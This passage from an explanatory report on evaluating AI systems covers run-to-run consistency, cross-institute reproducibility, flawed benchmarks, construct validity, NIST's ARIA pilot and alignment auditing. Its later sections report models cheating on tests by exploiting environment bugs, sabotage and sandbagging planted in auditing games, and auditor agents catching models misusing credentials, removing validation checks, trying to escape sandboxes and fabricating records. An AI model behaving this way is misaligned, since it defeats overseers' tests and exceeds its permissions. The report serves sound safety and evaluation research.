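where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if only three do. Five runs flatter an erratic agent a little. A task that the agent passes exactly half the time should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Consistency was low for every model, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and the accuracy of agents' confidence in their own work into one reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months of releases.

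The results on harm are more encouraging. The combined score leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average can hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the most recent leading models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But a language model judged the violations, and 26 tasks are far too few to set a low upper limit on how often a rare harm occurs.

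The consistency component of the score also depends partly on whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order. That might matter to an auditor, but probably not to a customer who gets the right refund.

How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot into service, but warn against assuming that meeting them is enough.

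### When different institutes ran the same tests

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore checked whether they could reproduce each other's results by testing the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet the scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

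The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap in their scores to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer from the model's text. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. If Singapore had repeated its original test, it would probably have kept getting about 90%. The margins of error on the other two scores were only about half a point because they covered chance variation but not differences in set-up.

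On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3%. The Singaporean team also used basic instructions but added four examples, and got 77.5%. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time refining the instructions and got 82.7%. Each score is correct for the instructions used, but if the pass mark had been 80%, the model would have passed only the American version of the test.

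The institutes' second exercise covered safety across languages, and their third, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested agents. The third was more a study of which settings matter than an attempt to reproduce one another's scores. On Intercode, the institutes ran each task ten times. One agent passed some attempts and failed others on 49% of the tasks, and the second agent did so on 57%. The result of a single run was therefore partly luck for about half of the tasks.

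The average over all tasks was steadier. Its uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off. A likely reason is that extra runs do nothing about the choice of tasks. If T tasks are a random sample of the work and evaluators run each of them K times, the standard error of the average (its typical error through chance) is

√[(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / T].

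For the agent in the middle row of the table above, this is 3.0 percentage points with one run of 100 tasks, 2.2 with five runs and 2.1 with ten. Adding more runs never brings it below 2.0, so evaluators need more tasks to reduce it further.

The tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information had 156 tasks per language, and each agent attempted each task once. A difference of two percentage points came to about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

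### What a rerun needs

For a rerun to mean anything, the second team has to know what the first team did. The institutes' experience suggests recording at least:

- the exact version of the model, who hosts it and whether anyone has compressed it to run more cheaply;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the limits on tokens and the number of runs;
- the full instructions and examples, the tools and any filters;
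- the version of the benchmark, the rule for extracting answers, and the grader's own version and instructions;
- the transcript and result of every attempt, including those that crashed or that the team left out.

A team that wants to repeat its own test should hold all the settings fixed. To learn whether a finding depends on the settings, it should vary them one at a time. Some providers may not offer a version of their model that stays fixed. Evaluators can then rerun a small set of reference tasks regularly and look for sudden changes in the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends trying different settings on a few representative tasks before the full evaluation. After the first exercise, the institutes also discussed registering their plans in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. The network's later guidance, NAAIMES (2026), gives steps for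 running evaluations, tracking results and debugging.

The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues for releasing results item by item in as much detail as possible, which would let outsiders check for clustered failures. But if the questions and answers are public, developers may train later models on them, even by accident. One compromise is to publish the settings and the results for each item, but share the questions only with people who agree to keep them private.

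### Stable results that are wrong

Each agent in the joint exercise failed Intercode's task 7 on all ten attempts. These twenty failures may not show that the task was too hard for the agents, because it required a file from the internet that the test environment apparently could not reach. The institutes could open the file in an ordinary browser. In task 79, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail.

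Faults like these can be common. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Accuracy was much higher on those 26 than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer every time is consistently marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

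OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts had checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For the audit, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

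They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests depended on details that the problem did not require. For example, one test called a function by a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500, so an honest solver might find it hard to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

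Some models could pass flawed problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of original fixes or problem statements from memory. Bad tests lowered scores on the benchmark and memorised answers raised them, and running it more times would have corrected neither error. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

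The same can happen in a safety test. In some tasks of the joint exercise, the testers hid a malicious instruction in a web page or a social media profile to see whether the agent would obey it. Agents sometimes copied the instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command. This would seem to count as a pass under the exercise's rules, and a rerun would probably produce another pass, even though a more realistic attack might have worked.

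Sometimes the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment to find out about hidden tests, for instance, and in one task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

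| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, so the differences between them are not due to chance. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty under one scoring rule and does not include the other two estimates. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

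Each rule measures something slightly different. Scoring cheating as failure shows how well the model did legitimately, though it may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for exploiting the test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The cheating is itself an important result for someone worried about harm, and a single time horizon would not show it.

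### What repetition can establish

Repeated runs show how precise a score is under stated conditions. If a safety score varies by three points from run to run, a one-point improvement in a single run is weak evidence that the system is safer. Repetition can also expose some faults in a test. A task that every capable system fails every time is worth checking for errors, and OpenAI's audit began with repeated failures.

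Repeating a test is particularly useful for detecting regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and fail in the new one. Suppose an agent passes a refund task in ten out of ten runs before an update and in four out of ten afterwards. If the update had changed nothing, a drop that large would happen by chance about once in 200 times. If the team tests 100 tasks, one such drop could easily be luck, so the team should run that task again before blaming the update.

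Comparing two versions under fixed conditions is also more precise than testing them on separate sets of tasks. If the same tasks are hard for both, the differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Many faults in the test cancel out too, since a wrong answer key lowers both scores equally. Faults do not cancel out if only one version has memorised the answers or exploits a bug. That version can then look better on every rerun, so the transcripts of successful runs are worth reading as well as those of failed ones.

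## Whether the test measures the goals and harms of the place of use

A stable score doesn't show that the tests capture the setting's goals and harms (premise 2) or that the test conditions represent real use (premise 4). People who design context-driven evaluations try to make sure of both before they run any tests, largely by asking the people involved what matters to them.

### From worries to indicators

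Evaluators first ask users, affected people and experts in the field what would count as success and as harm. They then define each concept that comes up, choose indicators (things someone can observe and count), and check that the indicators work before writing the tasks.

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe the early steps, which they call context specification. In their hypothetical example, a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees wants to use software that ranks applicants for the job of operations controller. Recruiters can also ask a chatbot about the applicants.

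The company's staff begin with ordinary worries, such as whether the tool will save time or create extra work, and whether people will come to rely on it too much. The evaluation team turns each worry into a construct, a concept defined clearly enough to measure. One indicator of over-reliance could be how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and in which direction. Before using this indicator, the team has to find out whether anyone records those decisions.

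The team then works out how the software's behaviour could lead to good or bad outcomes. Recruiters in a hurry might pick whoever is at the top of the list. The chatbot's summary might influence their view of a candidate before they read the application. The ranking might favour skills that have little to do with managing a disrupted railway. Someone could study the last problem at a computer, using old applications, but would have to watch recruiters at work to study the first two. The team records all of this in a short document called a Context Brief, along with the decision at stake and whatever remains uncertain.

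Holmes and colleagues allow evaluators to use language models to summarise policies and suggest topics, but they think learning about time pressure and informal workarounds usually requires talking to people. The method is plausible, but they have not yet tried it in a real deployment, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to better evaluations. It depends on accurate internal documents and on staff who can run good interviews, and many organisations lack both. Office politics may also limit what people are willing to say.

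In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) lists the four stages of NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon method: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. He suggests that anyone relying on the results should ask, among other things, what the evaluators did not test.

### How to check that a score is valid

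Evaluators can't measure "safety" or "over-reliance" directly, so they can't compare a score with the true value. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. They developed the idea of construct validity, which is how well a score measures what people say it measures, and they look for several kinds of evidence of it.

A test's tasks should cover all the important parts of the concept it is meant to measure. This is called content validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

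A score should also agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with measures of something else (discriminant validity). If a safety score rises whenever a model writes longer answers, the score may partly measure length. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Finally, a score should predict later outcomes (predictive validity). This check is the most important one for someone worried about harm, and it is usually the slowest.

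Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark designers deal with these questions. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The table gives some of the results.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
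|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% measured something whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the 445 benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept.

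These percentages are approximate. One expert coded most of the papers, and when two experts coded the same 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Bean and colleagues counted what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody wrote a justification for it. They did not study tests that companies release without peer review or evaluations that organisations build for a single workplace. Still, a buyer who hears that a model did well on a "harmlessness" benchmark can't assume that anyone checked whether the benchmark measures harm.

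### Testing the system together with its users

Even a valid measure of a system's answers leaves out what people do with them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three orders of effect. First-order effects, the only ones benchmarks measure, are the immediate outputs, such as an inaccurate summary of a job application. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of use, for instance if recruiters stop reading applications. Third-order effects are broader changes in society, perhaps in who applies for such jobs.

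Schwartz and colleagues propose adding field tests, in which ordinary people use a system over several sessions in semi-controlled conditions while researchers collect logs and survey answers. Red-teaming would find failures, and field tests would show how often they happen in normal use. Their position paper argues for this approach but doesn't test it. They acknowledge that the work is slow and expensive, and that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically produce findings about the economy or democracy.

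Several of the same researchers had helped plan a NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tried a similar combination on a small scale. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* says the programme aims to understand how, when and for whom AI's risks materialise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and helping with travel plans.

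The tasks stood in for more serious concerns: the television task for private or dangerous information, the meal task for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and the travel task for confident falsehoods. Engineers ran scripted prompts, red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them for ordinary requests. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), any US resident could apply to join the red-teaming.

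*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned the results into scores. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. The team converted the labels and answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and took the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

The meal planner scored 6.30 on eight scripted prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field tests. A higher score is worse, and the overall score is the highest of the three, so the planner got 6.30 overall rather than the average of about 4.2. Oddly, it looked worse on the scripted prompts than when people were trying to break it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not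 have resembled real requests. They also note that the high scores came from small samples.

The first explanation can't be complete. The full report (NIST, 2025) gives the planner's score for basic functionality as 9.00 on the scripted prompts and 1.88 in the field tests, and annotators judged both. One of the scripted prompts was probably not a common request. It asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

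It was also difficult to decide whether an application had broken a rule, even one as simple as not revealing a plot. The pilot counted withholding permitted information as a violation too. Annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and couldn't tell in 111 cases. A smaller set of calibrated judgements had 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Excluding the unclear cases, violations made up 29% of the first set and 18% of the second, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

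The pilot showed that evaluators can combine scripted tests, red-teaming and field tests, and that differences between their results can be informative. It provided little evidence about harm in deployment. The scores covered only validity and reliability, and NIST chose the questions that measured them after testing had ended, though it plans to choose them at the design stage in future evaluations. Field testers were asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the scores did not include their answers, which would not have shown whether the meal caused an allergic reaction. The stand-in tasks also need evidence of predictive validity, because an application could withhold the ending of a series and still reveal a customer's address. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for further evaluations of this kind.

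### A worked example: advice on urgent care

Suppose a city's health service wants a chatbot that tells the public whether to seek urgent care. The service interviews patients, carers, emergency doctors, pharmacists and receptionists. They agree on the goal that people who need urgent care should get it the same day, and everyone else should book a routine appointment or look after themselves at home. They also name four harms that the service can test for. All numbers in this example, including the severity weights, are hypothetical.

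| Goal or harm | Indicator | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the right level of care | The advice matches the level that a panel of clinicians chose | none |
| False reassurance | The panel says urgent, and the chatbot says to wait | 100 |
| Needless alarm | The panel says not urgent, and the chatbot says to go now | 1 |
| Unclear advice | A reader without medical training can't say what to do next | 2 |
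| Unsafe home remedy | A pharmacist judges the suggested remedy dangerous for that patient | 20 |

Before writing the full test, the service checks the indicators. A second panel judges a sample of cases without seeing the first panel's answers. If the panels often disagree about what is urgent, the false-reassurance score will depend on which panel the service asked. The service also gives the graders some answers with deliberate mistakes to see whether they notice. Experienced nurses should give poor ratings to the answers that the indicators flag, and an answer's score should not improve just because it is long or polite.

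The test cases need to cover children, pregnant women, people with long-term illnesses and people writing in a second language. They should also reflect how patients describe their symptoms. A man might write that his shoulder aches after moving furniture and mention his tight chest only when asked. A case that lists every symptom at the start would test the chatbot's medical knowledge but not whether it asks the right questions.

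During the interviews, a carer raises a fifth harm. If the chatbot sends her mother to hospital twice for nothing, her mother may ignore it the third time, when she is having a heart attack. The test misses this harm because each item is a single conversation with a new patient. It would count the third conversation as a success, since the chatbot gave the right advice.

The developer offers two versions of the chatbot. The cautious version falsely reassures 2% of people who need urgent care and needlessly alarms 20% of those who don't. The relaxed version falsely reassures 8% and needlessly alarms 5%. In a typical group of 10,000 users, 500 need urgent care. The lower rows of the table give the expected harm, with each event weighted by its severity.

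| Per 10,000 users | Cautious version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurances | 10 | 40 |
| Needless alarms | 1,900 | 475 |
| Unclear answers | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe remedies | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm with the original weights | 3,500 | 5,075 |
| Expected harm if a false reassurance weighs 30 | 2,800 | 2,275 |
| Expected harm if a needless alarm weighs 3 | 7,300 | 6,025 |

With the original weights, which treat a false reassurance as 100 times as bad as a needless alarm, the cautious version does less harm. If a false reassurance is only 30 times as bad, the relaxed version does less. The relaxed version also does less harm if needless alarms are given a weight of 3, which might be reasonable where patients pay for each visit and a bill could be a week's wages. The relaxed version causes 30 more false reassurances but 1,425 fewer needless alarms, so the two versions do equal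 harm when a false reassurance is 47.5 times as bad as a needless alarm. "Minimises harm" could therefore truthfully describe either version, depending on the weights.

A buyer who looked only at accuracy, the score for the goal, would choose the relaxed version. If unclear answers count as misses, it gives the right advice to about 93% of users, compared with about 79% for the cautious version. But it leaves four times as many people at home who need urgent care. A single weight for false reassurance is also crude, since it treats a heart attack and an infected finger alike. A better specification would group urgent cases by severity.

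### What tailoring gains and loses

The test measures what the city needs to know, but its results may not apply elsewhere. Suppose a night-time telephone service is considering the same chatbot, and 10% of its callers need urgent care, compared with 5% in the city. If the error rates stay the same and a false reassurance has a weight of 30, the cautious version does less harm there, although the relaxed version did less in the city. In a village three hours from the nearest hospital, advice to "go now" has different consequences, and the panel might classify many cases differently.

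Tailored tests are also hard to compare. If ten cities each write their own cases and choose their own weights, a regulator can't use the scores to find the product that misses the fewest heart attacks. NIST warns against comparing the ARIA scores in its published results because each of the three applications had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues also advise against ranking the models, because the scores do not yet account for uncertainty.

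Standard tests make comparison easier, and they can be much larger because many organisations share the cost. A city that can afford only 200 urgent cases of its own can't rule out a false-reassurance rate of 1.5%, even if the chatbot gets every case right. More people also examine a public test, so someone is more likely to find its mistakes. But a standard test may leave out the languages, opening hours and ambulance delays that determine whether the advice is useful in a particular city.

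Standard and tailored tests can both mislead when a good score becomes the goal. Marks reports that NIST's draft warns about this problem, known as Goodhart's law, for benchmarks. Developers can train a model to do well on a standard test without making it much better in use. With a tailored test, a vendor that helps write the specification can leave out the harms its product causes most often.

Holmes and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to what is being measured. A controlled test is enough to measure how the system behaves on its own, but measuring over-reliance under pressure requires observing people at work. For the chatbot, the city could combine a large shared set of medical cases with a smaller local set. If the developer published the rate of each harm separately for urgent and non-urgent cases, every buyer could apply its own weights and patient mix. That would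 restore much of the comparability, but it wouldn't help with harms that arise only locally.

### Who decides which harms count

Whoever commissions an evaluation usually has the most influence over what it measures. In an interview with AFCEA, a defence technology association, ARIA's leader at the time said the pilot's scenarios came from NIST's own list of risks. Outsiders can criticise a public list like this, but using one is not the same as consulting the people a particular system will affect.

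Holmes and colleagues want to include people who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria, as well as users and managers. Schwartz and colleagues point to a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, that begins by identifying the groups most likely to suffer harm. It then gives outsiders more say in riskier projects, from informing them to sharing power with them. These consultations take time, and the people with the most at stake may have the least time to attend. Patients who have given up on the health service are also unlikely to come to its workshop.

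Consultation may not produce agreement. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room may give needless alarms a high weight, while someone whose father died after bad advice may think that no number of wasted trips compares with one death. Averaging their weights would produce a single answer but hide the disagreement. The city could instead calculate expected harm separately with each group's weights. If the same version has the lowest expected harm under every group's weights, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, someone has to decide between the groups, and running more test cases won't settle that choice.

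### Harms that no single answer causes

Some harms build up over many conversations or fall on people who never used the system. The carer's worry about her mother is one example, and crowding at urgent care is another. The cautious version needlessly sends 1,425 more people per 10,000 users to urgent care than the relaxed version does. Other patients then wait longer, and some may get worse. A grader could read every conversation and find nothing that harmed those patients, because one extra visitor makes hardly any difference.

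Evaluators can look for some of these effects if they study more than single conversations. They could follow the same users over several months to see whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. To study crowding, the city would have to release the chatbot in some districts and compare waiting times there with those in districts without it. Even then, a flu outbreak or a staff shortage could obscure the effect.

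Before release, the city can at least calculate how large the harm left out of the test would have to be to change its decision. With the original weights, the cautious version is better as long as each needless visit does less than about 1.1 units of harm to other patients, which is roughly the harm it does to the person who makes the trip. The true figure is probably far lower in a hospital with empty beds, but it could well be higher in one where patients already wait in corridors. The cautious version would then do more harm in the city than the other version, even though it did less in the test.

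## Deliberate searches for failure

The city's test covers only the harms that people mentioned in interviews. To find others, a red-teamer can look for something odd in a reply and pursue it in the next request. In automated auditing, an AI agent does the same, often in hundreds of conversations at once. Because each attempt builds on the last, this kind of search can find unusual failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but it is also harder to know how much to conclude when the search finds nothing.

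### What a search can prove

If an auditor can repeatedly get the city's chatbot to tell a patient with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday, that proves the chatbot can give this advice, however well it answers other questions. If the auditor finds no such advice after a search that would almost certainly have found it, the city has good reason to think the chatbot doesn't give it. A careless search that finds nothing is almost no evidence of that.

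Kaur measures this difference with two rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a search turns up harm if the system has an unacceptable fault, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. The second rate can be well above zero, because a persistent expert may get an isolated bad answer out of a system that is safe enough overall. If n separate searches all find nothing, the evidence that the system is acceptable, in bits, is

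n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)].

Each bit halves the odds that the system has the fault. The formula is the same as the likelihood ratio for a clean run on a fixed test set, except that it uses a search's success rates instead of the harm rates.

A search with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 comes up empty for 10% of faulty systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so an empty search is nine times as likely with an acceptable system. It provides log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of evidence, and someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of a fault at 10%. An evaluator using a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to get as much evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

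A search with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85 comes up empty for 10% of faulty systems and 15% of acceptable ones, a ratio of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Five such searches that all come up empty provide 2.92 bits, still less than the single search above. The city would hardly ever get even this much reassurance, because an acceptable system would survive all five searches only about once in 13,000 times. The city would learn little from a successful attack about which kind of system it had, because the search usually succeeds against both.

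Both searches succeed against 90% of faulty systems, so a report that gave only this attack success rate would make them look equally good. Kaur chose the rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on any real procedure.

### Campaigns and controls

The n in the formula counts whole campaigns, however many prompts each one contains. An expert who decides early on that the chatbot's weak spot is drug doses may spend a hundred attempts on doses and never test for the chest-pain problem. Treating those attempts as a hundred independent trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317, far more than the evidence justifies. For a second trial, Kaur requires rerunning the procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

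Evaluators cannot estimate q₁ by searching the system in question, because they don't know whether it has the fault. They need to run the same search on a positive control, a system known to have the fault, and count how often the search succeeds. The city could ask the developer to train a version of the chatbot that wrongly reassures people with chest pain, then give it to the auditors without telling them which version it was. Running the search on a negative control, a version known to be acceptable, would give an estimate of q₀. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The estimate of q₁ will be too high if the real system, unlike the control, detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

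### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have begun to run these controls in the form of auditing games. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team that doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game at Anthropic in which three of four human teams discovered a goal that a model had learned to keep secret.

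Human auditors can't play the same auditing game twice, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Their summary, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would produce at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling many runs helped less than their number suggests. A separate agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts.

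For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and trained the models not to confess to them. One model flattered every user, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

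With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool, a second model that wrote a wide variety of prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%. How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A stronger agent might do better on both groups.

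*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it, and added two models without this training. An auditing agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly.

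The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest game, which came from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. The other three did not, but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They caught one of the two faulty models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. In the second phase, they could also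 train the models, which exposed the faulty model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

| Search | Faulty models found | Fault-free models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, human teams | by 3 of 4 teams | none in the game |
| Hidden goal, single agent | in 13% of runs | none in the game |
| AuditBench, chat alone | in 35.5% of runs | none in the game |
| AuditBench, best tool | in 58.0% of runs | none in the game |
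| Open sabotage, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Hidden ability, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The middle column estimates q₁ and the last column q₀. Four of the six rows have no estimate of q₀, so they can't be used to calculate how strong the evidence from an empty search is. The other two rows cover five models each. Finding three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and flagging none out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. In the sabotage game, the conversations are better evidence than the counts, because some contained open statements of a plan to sabotage the company. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

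An average detection rate can also make repeated searches look more reliable than they are. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone identified one behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17. Suppose a model has one of these two faults, and either is equally likely. If each search had the average detection rate of 60%, five searches would all miss the fault about 1% of the time. The true figure is about 11%, because every repeat has the same low chance of finding the second fault. Changing the method can help more than repeating it. When the agent could also read reports from Petri, it caught the second fault in 41 of 64 runs, although it caught the first in only 37.

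It is unclear whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make a planted fault easier to detect than one that emerged diffusely. But in the game with hidden abilities, people were trying to fool the auditors. The game is therefore a fair model of a dishonest developer, but it may overstate how hard it is to find faults that arise by accident.

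### What OpenAI's auditor agents found

In a post on measuring whether its models behave as intended, OpenAI describes auditor agents with a large amount of computing power. They can change a task and its surroundings, watch what the model does and adapt the next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task and removing validation checks that blocked them. Models also tried to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user.

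OpenAI wants these searches to cover failures that are too rare to show up in routine use, that need conditions its existing tests leave out, or that are too serious to wait for. After an auditor provokes a failure, the company can check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained it. It also confirms findings that reveal a gap in its fixed tests and turns them into new tests that it can repeat on later models. It plans to make such audits a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

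These findings don't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because the auditors create the situations they test. Suppose a model makes up replacement records half the time when data goes missing, which happens in one task in 100,000. An auditor who deletes the data will see invented records in half of the runs, but users will get them in one task in 200,000. If data went missing in one task in 100, the audit result would be the same, but users would get invented records in one task in 200. Treutlein and colleagues similarly say that Petri's scores can rank models but mean nothing in absolute terms, because they depend on an arbitrary and hostile mix of prompts.

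OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often its auditors detect faults in models known to have them. Readers can therefore accept the four kinds of failure as real, but can't tell how reassuring it would be if the auditors found nothing in the next model.

### Can a search show that a model lacks an ability?

A developer may want to claim that a model couldn't help anyone build a weapon even if it tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can never establish this. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, so tests set a lower bound on what it can do. But a model that fails might have succeeded with a better method, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether it has performed as well as it can.

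Their main example comes from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The original 5% was therefore far too low to be an upper bound on what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse. People can misuse only the abilities they can draw out of a model, so evaluators who are better at this than any attacker could rule out misuse. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of that standard, and that evaluators lose much of their advantage once attackers have their own copy of the model. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

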